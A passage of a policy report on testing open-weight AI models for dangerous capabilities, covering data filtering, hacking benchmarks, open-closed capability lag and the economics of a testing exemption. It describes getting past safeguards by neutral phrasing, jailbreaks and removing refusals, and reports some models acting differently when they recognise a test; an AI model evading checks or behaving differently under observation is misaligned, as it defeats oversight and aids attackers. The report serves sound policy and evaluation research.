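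In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried training models without teaching them about biological threats. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For some models, the researchers first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

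The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless topics that lie close to dangerous ones. Choosing the longest answer every time was enough to score 46%, so they dropped questions that models could get right by such tricks. On a harder format, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

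O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those defences.

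Withstanding ten thousand steps offers limited protection, because the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to start it could afford to run it for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP material alone cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop an amateur, but a government could pay it.

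The filtered models also did well when the researchers gave them the relevant passage. A model with a search tool may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, though a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

Filtering does not always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as you would expect from its general ability. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and developers rarely publish them.

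Two papers from 2026 improve on the method, so far only in small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. To restore the lost ability in models of 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as when a leading method had erased the knowledge from a finished model. This advantage grew with model size, but larger models also needed less text, relative to their original training, to recover filtered knowledge. *DETER* (2026) describes training the model against the unwanted knowledge during its original training, which worked best when combined with filtering. The experiments used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in models of up to about 1 billion weights, so they don't establish that the method works for real hazards or larger models.

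It is also unclear whether filtering could do much about hacking. Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts that appear in relatively few documents, whereas the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and defending it. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, the capability that the American framework measures.

### What a sound test would include

Few developers test open weights in this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated using all four practices the paper proposes, and most were evaluated using none. Casper and colleagues had earlier reviewed the most popular open-weight models of 2025 and found that only gpt-oss came with a published test of hostile fine-tuning.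 Casper worked on both reviews and on *Deep Ignorance*, so much of the evidence on this subject comes from a small group of researchers.

At least one American developer has since followed OpenAI's example. Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organizations tested Inkling before release and that the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. The company describes removing refusals, but not training the model to be more dangerous as OpenAI had done, so its test was narrower.

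Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to the account it wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions, and the company then offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An open-weight developer can therefore test a model before publishing its weights, even in a competitive market and without a request from an American official.

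A sound test needs white-box access, so that testers can do what an attacker would. They should remove the model's refusals, train it on harmful tasks in each area of concern, and give it search tools, relevant documents and good software for running long tasks. They should also try several kinds of modification, since a defence that stops one may fail against another. Researchers have used such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common toolkit and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

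Testers then need something to compare the results with. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on comparison with existing models, which shows the marginal risk. But as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn, if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, small increases can add up to a very dangerous model without any release failing the test. A fixed capability threshold would prevent this, and Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for open-weight models because developers can't rely on access controls after release. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training, tools or form of release.

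All this is expensive. A government test with the million-dollar computing budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker would use at least a tenth of the $10 million a year CAISI received. It may be more practical for the developer to do the fine-tuning and for officials to check the method and repeat part of it.

Even a good test shows only the minimum a model can do, because a more skilful attacker may get more out of it than the testers did. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research found more signs of this awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. Meta found that it affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of these concerned dangerous capabilities.

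Officials could avoid much of the false assurance by reporting a measurement instead of an approval. A report could identify the file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. It could also list the attacks, the budget, the date and the highest capability the testers reached. Oktenli himself wants developers to publish hashes and reproducible evaluations. Such a report would not assess the thousands of variants, but it would give officials and defenders the minimum capability they should expect from them.

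## How dangerous are the models that the exemption leaves untested?

By autumn 2026 the open-weight model with the strongest measured hacking ability was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in August. It can build working attacks on real software without human help, and it is about six months behind the best closed models. The American exemption had little to do with its release, because voluntary American rules were unlikely to affect Z.AI. The models that the exemption leaves untested are American and appear to be weaker, although officials have published much less about them.

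### How far open-weight models trail

The simplest way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find the first closed model that scored as well and compare their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. The institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network result less weight because it had few networks to test on. The testers also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

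Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the same method to Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each model with the trend among leading models.

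In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, an ability score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Each additional 200 points on this scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

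The research institute Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into an index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months, or 7 points. The lag is longer for hacking alone. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3's hacking score in October 2026 matched that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier.

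| Source of the estimate | Date | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| yaroslavvb, from Artificial Analysis scores | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months |
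| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different skills. CAISI's estimate gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it is a poor measure of any one danger. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition set, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100%, but it solved only about 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

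The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with models released about two months earlier, while CAISI, whose tests included some that aren't public, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with open models trailing by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figures are probably better evidence of what a model can do on an unfamiliar target.

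The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next good release.

### What the models can do in an attack

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic found in its own tests that the model could build complete exploits by itself, meaning code that turns a software flaw into some control over the system (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

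The security firm Irregular got a more modest result. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it was still behind those of the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it, including attackers.

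The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July shows how far the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models a month earlier. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for each, and measures how powerful an exploit it can build. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

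Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solution to any task in Irregular's hardest set.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found in early July that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which the British testers also found on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April.

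Earlier models were weaker. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. DeepSeek's 2025 models trailed American ones in performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

This report has no official results of this kind for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Tunguz notes that Alibaba previewed the model on 19 July.

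### How well they refuse

The reporters Baptista and Chen say Z.AI protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic was comparing its models with a competitor's, but CAISI found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

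GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved developing exploits, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them. An attacker who describes the job neutrally therefore hardly needs a jailbreak. The British testers had little trouble with DeepSeek V4 Pro either. It occasionally refused, mainly when they asked it to work out how a program functioned, so they asked again.

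In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, not whether they were correct, so the result measures willingness rather than skill. Virology is one of the few areas with a direct comparison. DeepSeek R1, an older model, scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of that report. The test score is only a proxy for how much the model would help in a laboratory. The UK institute warns against inferring anything about other dangers from its hacking results, so the coverage gap in biology remains largely unmeasured.

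Removing all of GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### How soon an open model catches up

The measured lags give an estimate of when a dangerous ability will reach open-weight models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. If the British institute's lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same between August and November 2026. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months gives October or November, and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives December.

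GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end. Z.AI announced it on 14 August and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month later, Fasano and colleagues judged that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The House committee cited a comparison of this kind when it wrote that the assumed six-month lag "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity.

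Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 only partly matches Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may well rival Mythos Preview at building exploits but trail it in hacking overall, which would also fit Irregular's result of 3 scenarios out of 13. The committee's claim is therefore too broad for cybersecurity in general, though it may be right about exploits.

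The same calculation for Mythos 5, which Anthropic's customers were using by June 2026, gives a range of October 2026 to January 2027. This assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the big advance that closed models made in the spring, and the UK institute explicitly said that its figures do not predict that. It also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best weights, but the House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

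Access to chips is the other uncertainty. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data needed for a competitive frontier model. The US government has tightened its limits since then, requiring licences from 19 November for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

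A slower schedule would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a developer's model is four months behind on release day. If the next one comes six months later, the lag grows to ten months by then and averages seven. If the next one comes a year later, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. Releases by other companies would fill some of that time. No chip rule affects weights people have already downloaded.

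### What a lagging model adds

A dangerous model may still have a low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk that exists without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that the open model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, they found that most of it had not shown how much risk open models added.

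There is a reasonable case that a model half a year behind the frontier adds little to the threat from hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, an exploit for it is useless. Axios reported in June that researchers could also find many of the same flaws without a frontier model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about such models may exceed the threat. It contrasts a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that they would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" with the joint test of Kimi K3. However, Kimi K3 is a poor stand-in for the stronger model that prompted Brockman's warning.

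The benefit of a head start depends on how fast fixes reach users. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before they ship the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only one click from a victim. Finding the flaw early does not prevent this kind of attack, which starts from the published fix, but shipping updates sooner would make Firefox users safer.

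The loss of supervision may matter more than open models' lag behind closed ones. Official comparisons test closed models with their outer safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3 at full ability without being observed. For a criminal who wants to avoid detection, the strongest usable model may therefore be an open one, even if a closed model scores much higher. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminal groups could use a privately run model of this level to help with many stages of an attack and direct teams of hacking agents through those stages.

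Open-weight models are cheap to use as well. A long run on the UK institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt costs a dollar, an attacker can make up for a low success rate with many attempts, at least against targets that don't notice the failures. The need for expensive servers temporarily keeps some people from using the largest models, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

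Some attackers already use these models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that a model can be useful in a serious attack without being the best available, though it doesn't show that the attack would have failed without the model, as it would have to in order to establish marginal risk.

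Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in the summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both claims are plausible, so GLM-5.3 probably adds little danger for a company with a good security team and quick updates, but a good deal for an organization that has neither.

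### Which of these models an American test could reach

All the models behind these lag estimates are Chinese. The House committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra trailed a Chinese model even on general ability. The White House could therefore close only a small part of the coverage gap at present by dropping the exemption.

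Chinese models also reduce the marginal risk of American ones. If Nvidia or Meta published a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, attackers would gain little, because they can already download GLM-5.3. An American release would add substantial danger if it was clearly more capable, or if it put the same ability into a model that was much smaller and cheaper to run. Testing before release would be most valuable in those cases. Such a release could come soon, since Meta plans to publish a version of Muse Spark and an American company could publish a frontier model's weights at any time.

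The danger of current American open-weight models is harder to judge. CAISI's assessments of the Chinese models GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are detailed and public. For OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling, the main evidence is worst-case or refusal-removal tests that the developers ran or commissioned. Officials have therefore told the public more about the Chinese models, which they could not have examined early, than about the American ones, whose makers would probably have agreed to early testing.

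### Testing after publication

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested the same model that an attacker would have, and Z.AI could not choose which results to release. American officials can usually test foreign models only in this way, and the results give companies and defenders an independent assessment of the threat they face.

Such tests come late, though. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the assessment appeared on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). The GLM-5.3 assessment came about three weeks after the planned release of the weights, and the Japanese results took two months. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. That would help defenders decide what to fix first, but it would leave testers very little time.

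CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was also milder than a real attack. The testers did not try versions of the model with its trained refusals removed, so their safeguard results show only how easily a person can misuse the model through prompts.

An alarming test result after a model's weights are published can only serve as a warning. Even that requires an official body to publish the result, and CAISI had stopped publishing its results by November.

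## Under what conditions would an exemption change how developers release models?

An exemption gives a developer a reason to publish a model's weights only if it would lose less by publishing them than by dealing with the test. A company that lives by selling access to a leading model would lose far more by publishing. One that earns its money elsewhere, for example from chips, might lose little. Where few companies make frontier models, one exempt release could cancel the benefit of testing all the other models.

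### When publishing is the cheaper choice

Let G be the profit a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights instead of keeping the model closed. Let T be the developer's loss from taking the test, including delay, disclosed secrets and the chance of a bad finding. Let R be its loss from refusing a voluntary test, such as hostility from officials, or blame if the model later causes harm.

A developer with a closed model can take the test or refuse it, so it pays T or R, whichever is smaller. Under the exemption, a developer that publishes the weights pays neither. Publishing to escape the test therefore makes sense only if

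G < min(T, R),

where min(T, R) is the smaller of the two costs.

To illustrate T and R with invented figures, suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $100 million in profit, and supporting the testers costs $10 million. An official order to take the model off the market would cost $2 billion, and the chance of such an order is 2% if the developer takes the test and 20% if it refuses. T is then $150 million (100 + 10 + 2% of 2,000) and R is $400 million (20% of 2,000), so the developer takes the test.

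If nobody minds when a developer refuses the test, R is zero. A developer that dislikes the test can then decline it and keep its model closed, so it doesn't need the exemption. Only developers with a negative G publish, and they would have published anyway. A voluntary regime without pressure to take part therefore gives no developer a reason to use the exemption, but the only developers who take the tests are those who expect to benefit from them.

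More pressure makes the exemption more attractive only until R exceeds T. Beyond that point, developers take the test, and raising R further doesn't push any more of them to publish their weights. Only a less burdensome test would then make the exemption less attractive.

T can also be negative if an official review wins customers. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million more, apart from the test, by publishing its weights than by selling access. If taking the test with a closed model is worth $50 million, the developer would do better to keep its weights closed and take it. Officials and smaller companies described this "seal of approval" effect in August.

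### Three developers

The table applies the condition to three imaginary developers, each with T = $150 million and R = $400 million.

| Developer | G (millions) | Cheapest way to stay closed (millions) | Choice under the exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to its model | $3,000 | $150 | Stays closed and takes the test | No movement |
| Sells chips | $50 | $150 | Publishes the weights | Leakage |
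| Would publish anyway | −$200 | $150 | Publishes the weights | Coverage gap |

The chip company gives up $50 million by publishing its model and saves $150 million. Its loss is small because a free model gives people a reason to buy its chips. The third developer earns more from an open model than a closed one, perhaps because free copies bring customers to its other services, so the exemption only spares it a test.

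If the government ended the exemption, the chip company would take the test and keep its model closed instead of publishing it. The third developer would also take the test but would still publish its model, so ending the exemption would change only what officials know about that model before its release.

The chip company's choice depends on these figures. If a faster test cut T to $40 million, the company would keep its model closed. It would also do so if R fell to $30 million, but then both it and the company that sells access would refuse the test, so weak pressure would prevent leakage only because the testing would stop too.

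The table probably overstates how many developers with a small G would switch, because it gives all three developers the same T. A month's delay hurts a company that sells access much more than one that can keep selling chips in the meantime. Developers with a small G will often have a small T for the same reason.

### Stronger models cost more to give away

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a similar choice in more detail. One company builds a general model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company fine-tunes it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ, and the first company pays a cost p if its model falls below it. That company keeps its model fully closed whenever

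p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here δ is the company's share of the revenue from a closed model, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, ε is the reputation the company gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. The left side corresponds to min(T, R) and the right side to G. If the company publishes the model, it loses this revenue and pays to prepare an open release, but it improves its reputation and avoids the running costs.

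A strong model earns a lot from subscriptions even if no one else improves it, so G generally rises with performance. Qiu and colleagues find that real releases fit this pattern. Closed models lead open ones by several months, and Google publishes weaker open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

This works in favour of the American framework, which reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, because the developers of those models tend to have the most to lose by publishing the weights. Developers of weaker models have less to lose, but they aren't asked to submit their models for testing. The exemption changes how a developer releases a model only when the model is state-of-the-art and the developer has little to gain from selling access to it.

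A chip company could be in that position. Qiu and colleagues treat the reward for openness as mainly reputation, but a better free model might also sell more chips, so a chip company's G need not rise with performance. They also leave out competition between developers and safety risks.

### Where the pressure comes from

Economists usually trace R to the threat of something worse. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements that polluters join because legislation might follow if they don't. *Motivating without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash) likewise concludes that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats.

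In June, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its top models, which showed American developers that their government can get a company to suspend its models. Fortune (2026) reported that when access returned, Anthropic's announcement suggested the company would work more closely with the White House.

But the order was not a punishment for refusing, since Anthropic had cooperated with officials before release. R depends on how much more likely such an order is for a developer that refuses the test than for one that takes it. In the invented example, if officials were equally likely to act against either, T would rise to $510 million and the developer would refuse. The executives who told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky evidently think refusal makes trouble more likely. R is therefore probably well above zero for the leading companies, but nobody outside government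 can estimate it closely while the framework is secret.

### When the regime still beats having none

A regime that causes some leakage may still do more good than harm. Suppose several developers would release closed models if there were no tests, and each model would do one unit of harm. Once the regime exists, a share s of them publish their weights to escape it. Testing reduces the harm from each of the others by a share q, because developers fix what the testers find. Publishing multiplies a model's harm by k. The average harm per model is then

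(1 − s)(1 − q) + sk.

The regime helps if this is less than 1. Multiplying out gives 1 − q − s + sq + sk < 1, or s(q + k − 1) < q. If publishing makes a model at least as harmful as before (k ≥ 1), the regime helps only while

s < q/(q + k − 1).

With q = 0.2 and k = 3, the limit is 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. Each test prevents 0.2 units of harm and each switch adds 2, so ten tested models offset one that switches, and the limit is one switch in every eleven models.

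The limit falls quickly as k rises:

| Harm multiplier k | Limit on s if tests cut harm by 20% | Limit on s if tests cut harm by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% |

No one has measured k. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests it could be above 1 because open-weight releases are irreversible and their safeguards are easier to remove, but doesn't estimate it. If a closed model's safeguards and account bans stop half the misuse that an open version would allow, k is 2, and if they stop nine-tenths, it is 10. Better protection for closed models therefore makes switching to open release more damaging. But if attackers can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little harm, however few safeguards it has.

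Percentages are also a little misleading when so few developers are involved. In August the framework seemed likely to include three companies. If each had one equally harmful model and one of them switched, s would be 33%. With q = 0.2 and k = 3, average harm would be 53% higher than with no regime. The regime would reduce average harm only if k were below 1.4. The practical question is therefore whether any single leading developer would switch.

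Developers who would publish anyway don't affect the limit, because their models cause the same harm with or without the regime. They do make the regime less useful. If half of all harm came from their models and nobody switched, a 20% cut in the other half would reduce the total by only 10%.

Research on pollution rules reached a similar result. In 2009 the economist Meredith Fowlie simulated the effect of state regulation on California's electricity industry. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) reports that total emissions could rise only if the producers outside the rule were sufficiently dirtier than those inside it. Likewise, if k is 1 in the AI calculation, the regime can't do worse than having none.

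Fowlie assumed that regulated firms could cut emissions only by producing less. Ritz assumed they could also adopt cleaner methods, which reduces leakage. AI testing is closer to Ritz's case, because developers usually respond to a bad finding by fixing the model rather than abandoning it.

Another way to express this limit is the leakage rate, which is the rise in harm outside the regime divided by the fall in harm inside it. If s is 5% and q and k are the same, harm rises by 0.15 units outside the regime and falls by 0.24 inside it, so the leakage rate is about 63%. The rate reaches 100% when s is at the 9% limit.

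### Whether voluntary programmes reduce harm

All of this assumes that testing does some good (q is above zero). Not every voluntary programme does. The trade association of the US chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, when public confidence in the industry was falling after disasters such as the one that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution and each company assessed its own progress. No outsider had to check those assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

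King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted heavily for their type of business were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation program. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models.

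*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reported a worse result, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Because firms chose whether to join, the study estimated this effect using factors that affected joining but shouldn't directly affect a given plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants.

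In an earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain why King and Lenox's findings were less conclusive. They say that one of King and Lenox's methods did not correct for the kind of firm that joins, and that the other might have missed a real effect because it relied on the few plants whose membership changed.

If AI testing worked like this, q would be zero or negative, and the regime could not withstand any switching. But Responsible Care required no outside checks before 2002, whereas government specialists carry out the AI tests and have found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King came to think in later work that effective programmes need impartial evaluation as well as outside pressure. King and Lenox also contrast Responsible Care with a more successful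 programme run by the nuclear power industry. Its organisers twice gave the government regulator their assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Other voluntary programmes have done better than Responsible Care. Innes and Sam (2008) found that 33/50, a federal programme that rewarded companies with lighter scrutiny, did reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find such programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or counterproductive. Coglianese and Nash add that when studies detect an effect, it is generally small. A 20% reduction may therefore be optimistic for AI testing, although the specific flaws that testers have found suggest that q is above zero.

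### When tested companies withdraw

A developer can also stop cooperating while keeping its model closed. An exempt rival makes this more likely, because a month's delay costs more if the rival can release immediately and take customers. Suppose this adds $300 million to the cost of the test for the company that sells access. T rises to $450 million, more than the $400 million cost of refusing, so the company refuses. It still doesn't publish the model's weights, because that would cost it $3 billion. The exemption might also reduce R, since it is harder to condemn a company for skipping a test that its rivals never faced.

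If a share w of developers withdraw, their models do the same harm as they would with no regime, and the limit on switching becomes

s < q(1 − w)/(q + k − 1).

With q = 0.2 and k = 3, the limit falls from about 9% to 7% if a quarter of developers withdraw. Withdrawal alone can't make the regime worse than no regime, but it leaves fewer tested models to make up for any that switch.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, explain why firms might hold back from voluntary programmes. When a government threatens to regulate a whole industry, each firm would prefer that the others do the work needed to avoid regulation. Their theory also suggests that even if some firms free-ride, enough others will cooperate to keep the programme credible, because stricter law would cost them more than cooperating. The largest AI developers may have the same reason to cooperate.

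Members of Responsible Care did not leave in large numbers, even though most chemical firms were outside it. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner firms were leaving. However, members could satisfy the codes with little effort, so this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a test that might delay a product by a month.

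Non-members of Responsible Care began improving faster after 1990, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. An AI regime might likewise put more pressure on exempt developers, though they could respond by pointing to their official exemption.

### When users move to exempt models

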